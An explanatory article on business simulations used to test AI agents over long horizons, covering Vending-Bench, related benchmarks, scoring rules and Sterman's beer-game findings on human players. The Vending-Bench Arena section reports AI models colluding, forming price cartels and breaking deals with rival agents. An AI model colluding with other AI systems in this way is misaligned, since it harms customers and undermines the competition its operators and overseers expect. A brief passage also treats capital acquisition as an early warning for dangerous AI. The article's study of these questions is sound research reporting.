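# Long-horizon business simulations as tests of AI agents: competence, drift and comparison with human players

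## What is a long-horizon business simulation, and why test AI agents with one?

A long-horizon business simulation is a computer program that imitates a small business and its market, and lets a player run the business for months or a year of simulated time. The player orders stock, sets prices and pays bills, while the program works out what customers buy and when deliveries arrive. Since 2025, researchers have used AI systems as the players. The business may be a vending machine, an online shop, a startup or one firm in a supply chain, and the score is usually the money left at the end. Vending-Bench 2 is a well-known example. Epoch AI, a research group that collects results on AI tests, describes it as a test of reliability over a long stretch of work rather than of reasoning in a single answer.

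### The agent, its context window and its notes

The AI player is an *agent*, which Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn, the model reads a text describing the situation and writes a request to use a tool, for example to email a supplier, change a price or check the bank balance. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

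The *harness* is everything around the model, including the loop, the tools, the memory and the prompts. A test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and the harness can greatly affect the result. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had eight models run a simulated online store, first with a bare loop and then with a richer harness that added planning, memory and code execution. Averaged over the models, final net assets were 53% higher with the richer harness. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max nearly tripled its result, while Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse. The individual figures are rough because each model had only three runs with each harness, but none of these scores measures the model alone.

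When the model chooses its next action, it can read only its *context window*, a stretch of recent text with a fixed maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A simulated year produces far more text than fits. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each model has a limit of 128,000 tokens. When the text reaches 120,000, the harness deletes the oldest exchanges until it has freed about 60,000, but keeps the opening instructions and the two newest exchanges. Over a year, Claude Opus 4.7 lost about four windows' worth of history this way, and GPT-5.5 lost 28.

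Deleted text is lost completely, so most harnesses let the agent keep notes outside the window. In E-Commerce Bench the agent can store up to 20 notes, and its instructions explain the deletion rule in advance, so it can decide what to save, such as a supplier's last price or the name of a supplier that cheated. To use a note, the agent must read it back into the window, where it takes up room and is eventually deleted again. An agent may also keep notes without using them. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business and never reread any of them, though they allow that writing the summaries may have helped it reason.

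### What makes a business task long

Many AI tests take hours but still end at a clear point. An agent fixing a bug, for example, has finished when the program passes its tests. Running a shop has no such end point. Fan and colleagues call it a continuing task, in which the agent keeps acting and the score accumulates.

Delay is the first source of difficulty. The *lead time* is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods, and the *supply line* is the goods ordered but not yet received. If a vending machine sells 20 cans a day and the lead time is five days, the agent has to reorder while it still has 100 cans, then remember for the next five days that more are on the way. It may order the same cans twice because it forgets the supply line, or try to fill the machine from an empty storeroom because it counts them as already delivered.

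Stock also ties up money. Cans that the agent paid for on Monday earn nothing until they sell, and meanwhile that money cannot buy a product that sells better. In MerchantBench, money gets tied up even though the store holds no stock. The store buys each item from a supplier only when a customer orders it, so it pays at once but does not receive the customer's payment until some time after delivery. It starts with only 2,000 yuan in cash, so a burst of sales can leave it short of money. In He, Jain and colleagues' *YC-Bench* (2026), the agent runs a startup whose payroll grows over time, so an early misjudgement reduces what the company can afford months later.

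The results of a decision may come so late that the agent cannot easily tell what caused them. In MerchantBench, refunds and bad reviews appear well after the agent chose the product, and they lower the store's rating, which reduces demand for everything else it sells. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a cross-border wholesale shop, describes this as a central difficulty of business in general, where the owner commits capital before any sale and later outcomes rarely show which earlier choice was responsible.

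Finally, errors compound. If each decision carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that ruins the run, an agent's chance of getting through 2,000 decisions without one would be 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5%. If the agent caught nine in ten of those mistakes in time, the chance would rise to about 82%. Real mistakes are not independent, and few are fatal on their own, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they suggest why noticing and repairing errors matters much more in a year of trading than in a single answer.

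Shi and colleagues argue that even a long run tests little if the products and the demand for them never change, presumably because an agent could find one routine that works and repeat it to the end. Their simulation uses a year of demand records for 98,843 real products, so that choices that work at one point stop working later.

### Coherence, drift, competence and outcome

*Coherence* means keeping beliefs, plans and actions consistent with the goal and with the true state of the business throughout a run. A "belief" here means only what the agent's text and actions take for granted, such as that a delivery has arrived. *Drift* is a gradual or sudden departure from the goal, the facts or a working policy. *Competence* is how good the agent's decisions are, such as its choices of price, supplier and quantity, given what it could know. The *outcome* is what the simulation scores at the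 end.

An invented example shows how the four differ. Three agents each start with $500, pay $2 a day for a vending machine site, and buy cans at $1.20 each.

- The first charges $1.25 and sells 30 cans a day. It restocks every morning, never loses track of an order and makes $1.50 a day on the cans, which does not cover the fee. After 365 days it has $317.50.
- The second charges $2.00, sells 20 cans a day and clears $14 after the fee. On day 40 it misreads a late delivery as fraud, stops trading and writes letters of complaint for the rest of the year while the fee runs on. It ends with $410.
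- The third follows the second agent's policy and keeps to it. It ends with $5,610.

The first agent is coherent but incompetent, while the second is competent until it drifts. They finish with similar balances, the second slightly ahead. Anyone who wants to improve either agent has to look at the record of the run, because the final balance doesn't show which fault to repair.

Actual runs tend to show both faults. In Backlund and Petersson's experiment, GPT-4o mini sold more items on average than the one human player (473 against 344) but finished with less ($582 against $844) because it set its prices too low. It also stopped operating around day 100.

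The line between coherence and competence is debatable. Shi and colleagues define long-term coherence as continuing to act purposefully over a long period *while adapting decisions to accumulated evidence*. By that standard the first agent also fails, because it never changed its price even though its bank balance fell every day. The narrower sense is more useful for diagnosis, because an agent that has lost track of its stock probably needs better records or memory, which wouldn't help an agent that reads its accounts correctly but charges the wrong price.

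*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes memory drift, in which an agent's stored knowledge gradually becomes less accurate, from goal drift, in which biases that build up in memory pull the agent's behaviour away from its original instructions. Repeated summarising is one cause of memory drift. For example, if a note says that a supplier delivers in three days except before holidays, a later summary may drop the exception, and the agent will then plan for three-day delivery all year. *Agent Drift* (2026), which concerns multi-agent systems, proposes a related mechanism in which an agent's output becomes part of its later input, so a small mistake can set a precedent for the next one.

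The outcome is what is true in the simulated world, regardless of what the agent reports. Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome there is whether the reservation exists in the database. For a simulated shop, the outcome is the money in the account, whatever the agent writes in its notes about how well the business is doing.

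### The two reasons given in 2025

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, gave two reasons for building Vending-Bench when they published it in February 2025. The first was that language models already did very well on academic questions and programming contests but had not become "digital co-workers" who could take over remote jobs. According to Backlund and Petersson, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that a lack of long-term coherence was the reason. The founders of Andon Labs therefore chose a business in which every step is easy. If a model can write an order, set a price and read a bank balance, but the business still fails, the cause should be the model's inability to coordinate those steps over time.

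Schulman himself was more guarded. In the May 2024 interview that they cite, Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the strong version of the idea comes mostly from the interviewer. Schulman agreed that better performance on long tasks "might go quite far", but he also said that models had other weaknesses, including trouble with thinking hard and with paying attention to what people ask of them, and he did not expect one improvement to fix everything. The first motive therefore rests on a hypothesis. The design also assumes that the separate steps are easy. That is true of sending an order, but it may not be true of finding the price that earns the most from customers whose demand is hidden, and an agent can fail at that while staying coherent.

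The second reason concerned safety. Running a business means acquiring capital and managing resources, and many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require a system that can do both. A test that tracks this ability could give early warning. Backlund and Petersson recognized that developers might also train their systems to score well on the test, and so advance the ability it was meant to track. Running a vending machine also only loosely resembles those scenarios. The agent is given starting money, a legal business and an order to make a profit, so a high score is evidence that it can accumulate money under those conditions but doesn't show whether it would try to without the order. Backlund and Petersson also don't specify a balance at which anyone should start to worry.

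The first reason Andon Labs gives for its successor test, *Vending-Bench 2*, is economic. The company expects that models will soon manage entire businesses, and to do so they will have to stay coherent and efficient over very long periods.

### From factory models to agent benchmarks

Business simulations are much older than AI agents. In 1956 the engineer Jay Forrester became a professor at the management school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and managers from General Electric asked him for advice about a Kentucky plant whose stocks kept rising and falling. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, recounts how Forrester simulated the plant on paper, using ideas about feedback from control engineering, and found an explanation for the swings. He followed this with an article in 1958 and, in 1961, the book *Industrial Dynamics*, which founded a field of research on delay and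 feedback in organisations. Computer-based business games for training managers also appeared in the late 1950s. In the 1960s MIT turned Forrester's problem into the beer game, in which, according to MIT News, people at four stations from retailer to brewery play through 50 simulated weeks. In 2025 Vending-Bench made a language model the manager, and more variants followed in 2026: a simulated year at a startup by He and colleagues, the 500-day software company of *CEO-Bench* (2026), the coffee supply chain of *CoffeeBench* (2026), in which six agents trade for 90 days, and then the online shops of Shi, Fan and Pan and their colleagues, which draw on data from real marketplaces. Forrester wanted to explain why a firm behaved as it did, and teachers wanted to improve the people who played, but the recent simulations are mainly used to compare players with one another.

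### Why a simulation and not a real shop

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a simulation. Most runs of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours of real time, and the model that lasted longest, o3-mini, reached 222 simulated days. A researcher can run a model five times in a few days. Repeating a year-long test five times in one real shop would take five years, and five shops tested at once would differ in location, weather and customers.

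Pan and colleagues add that an agent that errs in a live business can waste real capital, mislead customers or break regulations, and nobody can undo the losses. They also stress that a real market changes between attempts, so one agent may earn more than another because of the month in which it traded.

Simulations differ in how fully they solve this last problem. In Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' replies, which vary between runs, so one agent may get a more generous wholesaler than another by luck. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, customer demand follows set formulas, and any randomness comes from a recorded seed so that it repeats exactly. Explicit bargaining rules decide every price and concession, and a language model only puts the supplier's decision into words. The terms on offer therefore don't depend on chance, though the wording still varies between runs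 and may affect how an agent responds.

A recent experiment with real money illustrates how little a live test may yield. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs let three of the strongest current models start five businesses each, with $1,000 of capital apiece. All 15 lost money. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by average profit, with no sales and an average loss of $89, because it spent less than the others. At that rate of sales, telling a good seller from an idle one would take many more businesses or many more weeks, and no two agents would have faced the same customers.

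## How does a simulated vending business work, and how is it scored?

In a simulated vending business, a formula decides how many customers buy each day, whereas the 15 live businesses depended on real customers. Vending-Bench is one of the simplest such simulations. One agent runs one machine and receives all its information about the business as text.

### One turn of the loop

At each turn, the harness gives the model the latest 30,000 tokens of the run's history, roughly 20,000 English words. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours. When the agent has nothing more to do, it can call a tool to wait for the next day. In the morning, it receives a message listing what customers bought and any new e-mail. If the model writes text without calling a tool, the harness automatically reminds it to use one.

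Backlund and Petersson gave the agent three places to keep notes outside its context window, with no set limit on size. The scratchpad holds free text. The key-value store files each note under a label, so the agent could save a wholesaler's address under "soda supplier" and fetch it by that label months later.

The third store, a vector database, is useful when the agent no longer has the label. A small OpenAI model turns each note into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the agent searches, the software does the same to the query and looks for the notes whose embeddings point in the most similar direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. A search for "late delivery" could therefore find a note that reads "the cans still haven't come".

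Backlund and Petersson tried a bigger window as a possible remedy simpler than notes. They ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. The agents used their note tools about equally often at all three sizes. Backlund and Petersson point out that models generally perform less well when they have more text to read. However, five runs of one weak model per setting provide little evidence about how large a window a current model should have.

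### Buying stock by e-mail

The agent has to find its own suppliers. It uses the search engine Perplexity to look up which products sell well in vending machines and which wholesalers operate near its address, then writes to those wholesalers. They are real companies, but their replies are simulated. Overnight, the software looks up each company through Perplexity, and GPT-4o writes a plausible reply.

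To place an order, the agent must give the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the wholesaler to charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets another e-mail once they are in storage. The order confirmation gives an expected date, but the goods may arrive after the agent's first check that morning. This delay led to many of the early breakdowns.

Goods must be moved from storage into the machine before they can be sold. In the original Vending-Bench, this is done by a *sub-agent*, which stands in for a human worker or a robot. It can also check what is in the machine, set prices and collect the cash. The main agent can look up the sub-agent's abilities, give it instructions in ordinary language and question it afterwards. It learns about the machine through the sub-agent rather than directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked the sub-agent what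 it had done, while the other models generally delegated the task without following up. A diagram of the newer version, which Petersson showed in a 2026 talk, includes restocking, pricing and cash collection among the agent's own tools.

The machine has 12 slots, in four rows of three. Two rows take small items and two take large ones. GPT-4o classifies each product as small or large when the agent orders it.

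### How the simulation decides what customers buy

For each product, GPT-4o produces three numbers, which the software stores and reuses. The *reference price* is the price customers regard as normal. *Base sales* are the number of units sold per day at that price under ordinary conditions. *Price elasticity* is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%, so it is normally negative. The agent has to infer these numbers from its own sales.

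Once a day, the software works out the sales of every product. Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words, and the simplest way to write it as a formula is:

expected sales = base sales × [1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price] × weekday × month × weather × variety

The last four terms are multipliers. The machine sells more on a sunny weekend in June than on a rainy Monday in February. The variety multiplier is higher for a good range of products and cuts sales by up to 50% when there are too many. The software then adds random noise, rounds the result to a whole number and caps it at the stock in the machine.

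In an invented example, a can has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 6 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. It costs the agent $1.20, and all the multipliers are 1. At $2.00, the agent sells 6 cans and makes 6 × $0.80 = $4.80 a day. At $2.40, the price is 20% above the reference, so sales fall by 1.5 × 20% = 30%, to an average of 4.2 cans, and the agent makes 4.2 × $1.20 = $5.04 a day. If it had instead kept the price at $2.00 and negotiated the wholesaler down to $0.90, it would have made 6 × $1.10 = $6.60 a day.

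| Shelf price | Cost per can | Expected sales per day | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $1.20 | 8.25 | $2.48 |
| $2.00 | $1.20 | 6 | $4.80 |
| $2.27 | $1.20 | 4.8 | $5.12 |
| $2.40 | $1.20 | 4.2 | $5.04 |
| $3.00 | $1.20 | 1.5 | $2.70 |
| $2.00 | $0.90 | 6 | $6.60 |

At a cost of $1.20 a can, the best shelf price is about $2.27, which earns only 32 cents a day more than the reference price. The wholesaler's discount earns $1.80 a day more, so the purchase price matters more than the shelf price here, as long as the shelf price is roughly right. At $1.50, the agent sells more cans than at any other price in the table but makes about half the profit it would at the reference price, which resembles what happened to GPT-4o mini. The discount's advantage over a better shelf price also depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity were −0.5, raising the shelf price to $2.40 would bring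 daily profit to $6.48, nearly as much as with the discount.

The multipliers scale sales by the same proportion at every price, so the best price is the same on a busy Saturday as on a quiet Monday. The best price changes if the machine runs low on stock. With three cans left and no chance of restocking that day, the agent could charge $2.67 and still expect to sell all three.

The demand model in *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on real sales records, unlike the numbers above. The records cover six months of orders from 99 vending machines, 220,128 units in all. In the simulation, one agent manages 20 machines supplied from a shared warehouse for 180 days. When tested on eight weeks of sales not used to build it, the demand model came within 0.7% of the total volume. It was much less accurate for single machines, with weekly errors adding up to 47% of actual sales, compared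 with 56% for a forecast that simply repeats each machine's recent average.

But Shi, Li and colleagues made this test at reference prices only. They chose elasticities between 2.4 and 3.5 in size and did not check them against customers' behaviour. In both simulations, customers' response to a price change is therefore an assumption, and a pricing policy that does well there may not suit a real machine. Their comparison of benchmarks lists Vending-Bench as not open source, so outsiders can read how it works but can't look up the numbers that GPT-4o gave a particular product.

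### The fee, the message limit and bankruptcy

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for the machine. A run ends after 2,000 messages, however many simulated days have passed, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for 10 consecutive days.

The limit on messages puts careful agents at a disadvantage, because an agent that uses 20 messages per simulated day has only 100 days to sell, while one that uses 10 has 200. The limit also makes bankruptcy harder to reach than it seems. An agent that did nothing could pay the fee for 250 days, longer than the 222 days that o3-mini reached, so the agents that went bankrupt must have spent money they did not earn back.

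Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with different amounts of starting money and different fees, again with five runs per setting, and compared the number of items sold. Starting with $100 cut sales sharply. Starting with $2,500 raised them slightly, but the runs varied too much to support a firm conclusion. With a fee of $5, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not help. The agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day instead of working towards a sale. They suggest that it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost.

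### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025 and now lists the original as deprecated. The agent still starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but the run lasts a simulated year unless the agent fails to pay for more than 10 days in a row. Checking stock often no longer reduces the number of trading days. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. An agent that never sold anything would now go out of business soon after day 260, because $500 covers only 250 days of fees.

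Andon Labs based several other changes on its experience with real vending machines. In the new version, some suppliers are dishonest and may quote absurd prices or advertise one offer and then switch to a worse one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes another trick, an expensive "membership" on which the agent spent more than $9,000 in a single run. Honest suppliers also try to get as much as they can, so the agent has to bargain with everyone. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary of Andon Labs' page, describes Gemini 3 Pro answering a quote of $1.50 a can with a demand for $0.50 to $0.60. For the invented can, sold at $2.00, a cut from $1.50 to $0.60 would raise daily profit from $3.00 to $8.40.

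Deliveries can come late or, as Epoch AI notes, fail altogether. A supplier that has been reliable for months can also go out of business, and an agent that never looked for a second one may be left with an empty machine. Unhappy customers write in to demand refunds. To help the agent manage these problems, Andon Labs added better note-taking tools and a reminder system. An agent could, for example, set a reminder to check on an order the day after it was due.

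The model also sees more text before the harness trims it, 69,000 tokens according to the machine-written summary. According to the same summary, the agent pays $100 per million output tokens. Writing 20,000 tokens would then cost $2, as much as a day's fee, so long deliberation over a small decision could cost more than the decision is worth. Andon Labs puts a run's output at 60 to 100 million tokens. Paying for all of them would cost $6,000 to $10,000, close to what the strongest models have left at the end of the year, so Andon Labs' token count probably includes text the model reads as well as text it writes.

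The system prompt, the standing instructions for the run, gives the agent the name Charles Paxton and a job at an invented company, Vendings and Stuff. It also gives the addresses of the storeroom and the machine, both in San Francisco, and makes clear that the company will provide no further help. Its sentence about generating profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers also appears in the prompt for a real shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Under the rules, the real shop would go bankrupt as soon as its balance fell below zero, whereas the simulated business has ten days to recover.

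### From net worth to cash

The original Vending-Bench scores *net worth*, which is the agent's cash, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold goods valued at the wholesale price the agent paid. Vending-Bench 2 scores only the bank balance on the last day. Its prompt includes the warning "Unrealized potential profits do not count towards your balance". Andon Labs made the change so that agents would know exactly what to maximise, but it also changes which decisions are good.

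Buying stock doesn't change the net-worth score. An agent that spends $600 on 500 cans has $600 less in cash and $600 more in goods, even if it will never sell them. This holds even when the agent overpays, because a can bought for $2.40 counts as $2.40 even if another wholesaler would have sold it for half that.

This affected the 2025 results. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of restocking from its storeroom, and unsold goods piled up. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than the initial $500, and it was not this one. Under Vending-Bench 2's rules, the run with the highest net worth would have made no profit.

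The cash score penalises this kind of hoarding and requires the agent to plan for the end of the year. Stock left unsold on the last day is worth nothing, so the agent should stop ordering once new goods could not arrive and sell in time. It also has to empty the machine's cash box before the year ends, because only card payments reach the account automatically.

If the agent in the invented example has more cans than it can sell before the end, it should lower its price to maximise revenue, because the $1.20 it paid for each can has already been spent. At the best price, $1.67, it sells 7.5 cans a day and takes $12.50, whereas at $2.27 it would sell 4.8 and take $10.88. Under the net-worth score, however, the same price cut would be a mistake. It would lower the daily gain from $5.12 to $3.50, since every unsold can would still count as $1.20. Agents do prepare for the end of the year. Claude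 Opus 4.8, for example, kept separate notes called "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN", which Andon Labs cites as a sign of muddled record-keeping.

The cash score leaves out a full storeroom, a dependable wholesaler and satisfied customers, all of which would be valuable to an owner who meant to keep trading the next year. Shi, Li and colleagues kept a form of net worth in AutoVend and used other rules to discourage hoarding. Stock counts at cost, but it expires 30 or 90 days after it reaches the warehouse, and the agent pays a little rent each day for every unit stored there. Every product also has a set cost, so an agent cannot make its stock look more valuable by overpaying.

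A model's published score on Vending-Bench 2 is its average final balance across five runs. The leaderboard also offers the geometric mean, the fifth root of the five balances multiplied together, which is much more sensitive to a single bad run. If four runs ended with $10,000 and one with $100, the ordinary average would be $8,020 and the geometric mean about $3,980. The ordinary average suits someone who plans to run many such businesses and spread the losses across them, while the geometric mean better reflects the risk to someone with only one machine.

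### Several agents at one location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location and are scored separately. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which three models competed for a simulated year on a busy San Francisco street and wrote to one another under pseudonyms. The models knew their rivals were AI systems but not which model ran which machine, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site. The agents can trade goods and send each other money. They also have a tool for reporting another agent's unfair behaviour, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment in which oversight does not intervene.

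Competition changes the pricing problem because customers in the Arena "almost always pick the cheapest options", as Andon Labs puts it. Suppose for simplicity that two agents sell the invented can, both buy it at $1.20, and every customer goes to the cheaper machine. If both charge $2.00, they share the six sales and make $2.40 each. If one cuts its price to $1.90, it sells about 6.5 cans and makes $4.52, while the other sells none. The other then gains by charging $1.80, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $1.20 and neither earns much. An agent that buys at $0.90 can keep cutting after its rival has to stop, so a good supplier matters even more here than it does to an agent trading alone. If the two agreed to charge $2.27, they would make $2.56 each, which explains the appeal of the price cartels some models have formed.

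An Arena score depends on the opponents, so it can't be compared with a score from a different round. Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in one contest, but finished ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the five runs reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Arena scores and solo scores are also easy to mix up. In August 2026, both TechRepublic and Vending Times gave $11,182 as Claude Opus 5's average balance in the competition, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as its score when it runs a machine alone. It finished the Arena round with about $7,000, according to TechFeed, and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol.

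## What have decades of human play in the beer game shown?

In the *beer game*, players are each other's customers and suppliers, rather than competitors for the same customers as in Vending-Bench Arena. They share a single score, the total cost of keeping a supply chain stocked. The game tests only whether people can order the right amount of stock when deliveries take weeks, and leaves out prices, bargaining and fraud. Most people do this badly, and researchers have studied why for nearly forty years.

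### How the game works

Four players run the supply chain. The retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from the wholesaler. The wholesaler orders from the distributor, and the distributor orders from the factory, where the fourth player decides how much to brew. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes the board version, in which players move pennies, each standing for a case of beer, from one station to the next.

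Each simulated week, the player receives a delivery and then an order from their customer. The player ships as much as the stock allows and records any shortfall as a *backlog* to fill later. The player then makes the only decision in the game, which is how many cases to order from the next station up.

In most versions an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes another two to come back, so the lead time is four weeks, or longer if the supplier has run out. The factory needs three weeks to brew and can brew any amount. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of backlog costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost as low as possible, but its members may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

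Each player starts with 12 cases in stock, and four more are on the way at every stage. The only outside change during the game is in customer demand, which rises from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stays at eight until the end.

### Ten times the necessary cost

John Sterman, of MIT's management school, collected records of 48 games with 192 players over four years and published his results in *Management Science* in 1989. The players kept their accounts by hand, and he dropped the games with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 teams, or 44 people. Some were MIT students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and others were business executives. Each put a dollar into a pot for the team with the lowest cost. Sterman told them the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody could run down their stock as the end approached, as a sensible agent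 does in Vending-Bench 2.

The average team ran up a cost of $2,028. Sterman also simulated a simple ordering rule in all four positions, and the best settings he found cost $204, about a tenth as much. The rule had an advantage because he tuned it on the same demand pattern that the players had to discover as they went along. But he dropped games with accounting errors, which tended to have the highest costs, so his average probably understates the players' costs.

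| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of weekly orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Average cost to players | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Cost under the tuned rule | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

The games all followed a similar course. The retailer's stock fell first, then the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. As their stock fell, players ordered more, and backlogs grew to an average of 35 cases at their worst, usually between weeks 20 and 25. When the beer they had ordered arrived, stocks climbed to an average peak of 40 cases and orders collapsed.

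The growth of these swings from one station to the next is called the *bullwhip effect*. Researchers usually measure it by dividing the variance of the orders a player places by the variance of the orders that player receives. A ratio above 1 means the player has amplified the swings. In this experiment, the variance was 45 times as high at the factory as among the customers, who never bought more than eight cases a week.

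### Forgetting what is already on order

Sterman proposed that players order by a rule of thumb. They start from the demand they expect, then adjust for how far their stock and supply line are from where they want them:

O = max(0, D + α[(S* − S) + β(SL* − SL)])

- O is the number of cases ordered, which cannot be negative.
- D is expected demand, the player's forecast of incoming orders, which moves part of the way towards each new order.
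- S is the stock on hand less any backlog, and S* is the stock the player wants.
- SL is the supply line, here the beer on order, and SL* is the supply line the player wants.
- α (alpha) is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week.
- β (beta) is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. At 1 the player counts all of it, and at 0 an order is forgotten until it arrives.

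He illustrates a β of 0 with a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not come yet.

Suppose the two players in the table below each sell eight cases a week, have a four-week lead time and are 12 cases short of their desired stock. Both have an α of 1 and the right amount in the supply line, 32 cases. Each starts by ordering 20 cases, the usual eight plus the missing 12. A week later both are still 12 short because the extra cases haven't arrived. The player with a β of 1 counts the 12 extra cases in the supply line and goes back to ordering eight, while the player with a β of 0 ignores them and orders 20 again.

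| Week | Order, β = 1 | Stock against target | Order, β = 0 | Stock against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −12 | 20 | −12 |
| 2 | 8 | −12 | 20 | −12 |
| 3 | 8 | −12 | 20 | −12 |
| 4 | 8 | −12 | 20 | −12 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | +24 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | +36 |

Although customers buy eight cases every week throughout, the player who ignores the supply line ends up with 36 surplus cases. This player orders nothing from week 6 to week 12, by which time too little is on the way. In week 17 the stock is 24 cases short, twice the original shortage, and the next surplus reaches 64 cases in week 23.

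Sterman fitted the rule to his 44 players, and on average it explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders. The average α was 0.26 and the average β was 0.34, while the best value of both was 1. Only five players took account of more than two-thirds of their supply line. The estimates also suggest that players underestimated the delay. Even at the original demand of four cases a week, a player needs 16 cases on order to cover a four-week delay, but the typical target was about eight.

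Two of the factories show the effect of β. At one, where the player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0, incoming orders rose from four cases to 20, and the player raised production orders from four to 50. Stock later reached 69 cases, far more than the players downstream wanted. At the other factory, incoming orders rose as high as 50, but the player counted the whole supply line and corrected about a third of the gap each week. That player's orders rose by less than the incoming orders, which damped the swings.

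With α and β both at 1 and a fixed forecast, the rule becomes a *base-stock policy*, in which the player orders just enough to bring stock on hand plus the supply line, less unfilled orders, up to a fixed target. If customers buy four cases a week and the lead time is four weeks, the target is 16. Selling four leaves 12, so the player orders four. Each player therefore orders exactly what was ordered from them, and the swings do not grow.

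Random demand calls for a somewhat higher target. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) simulated a similar chain with demand from zero to eight units per period. The lowest-cost targets were 14 units for the factory and 20 for the other stations, which leaves margins of two and four units respectively. They also tested AI agents, using the 1989 estimates as a stand-in for human players.

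### Could the swings be rational?

The bullwhip effect also occurs outside the classroom. At Procter & Gamble, distributors' orders for diapers varied more than consumers' purchases could explain. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) cite this case in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* and offer a rival explanation, that sensible managers can produce the effect without making mistakes.

In an ideal case, past demand doesn't help predict future demand, suppliers never run out, placing an order has no fixed cost, and prices stay constant. The best policy is then to order up to a fixed target, and orders vary exactly as much as sales. Dropping any one of these four conditions is enough to produce a bullwhip, in which orders vary more than sales.

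Forecasting matters most for the beer game. Suppose a week of high demand tends to follow another, with demand D(t) = d + ρD(t−1) + u(t), where d is a constant, ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1 and u is random. A retailer who sees sales rise should expect them to stay high for a while and so hold more stock. Lee and colleagues show that the best order is last week's sales plus k times the latest change in sales, where k = ρ(1 − ρ^(L+1)) ÷ (1 − ρ) and L is the lead time.

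With ρ at 0.5 and a lead time of three weeks, k is about 0.94. If sales rise by ten cases, the retailer should order the extra ten and about nine more. The variance of the retailer's orders is then 2.8 times the variance of sales, and it would still be 1.75 times with no lead time. The wholesaler, who sees only the retailer's orders, has reason to forecast from them in the same way and amplify the swings again. The proof assumes that the retailer can return unwanted stock for free, but they argue that this matters little when demand varies only slightly around its average.

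The other three causes are rationing, batch ordering and price changes. Suppose a factory has 150 cases for two shops that each need 100, and divides them in proportion to orders. If both shops order honestly, each gets 75. If one orders 200 while the other still orders 100, the first gets the 100 it needs, so shops exaggerate their orders when they expect a shortage. If each order carries a fixed cost, shops save up their needs and order in batches. Lee and colleagues report that some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. When a supplier's price goes up and down, a sensible buyer stocks up at the low price and then orders little until the next discount.

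Rationing, batching and price changes play no part in the standard beer game, which leaves forecasting. Each player has only one customer, the brewery can produce any amount, small orders cost no more per case than large ones, and the price never changes. Lee and colleagues agreed, from their own experience of the game, that players lose track of beer they have already ordered. But they suggested that players who know nothing about demand are also right to treat a larger order as information about it. The 1989 experiment could not settle this, because customers really did double their purchases without warning.

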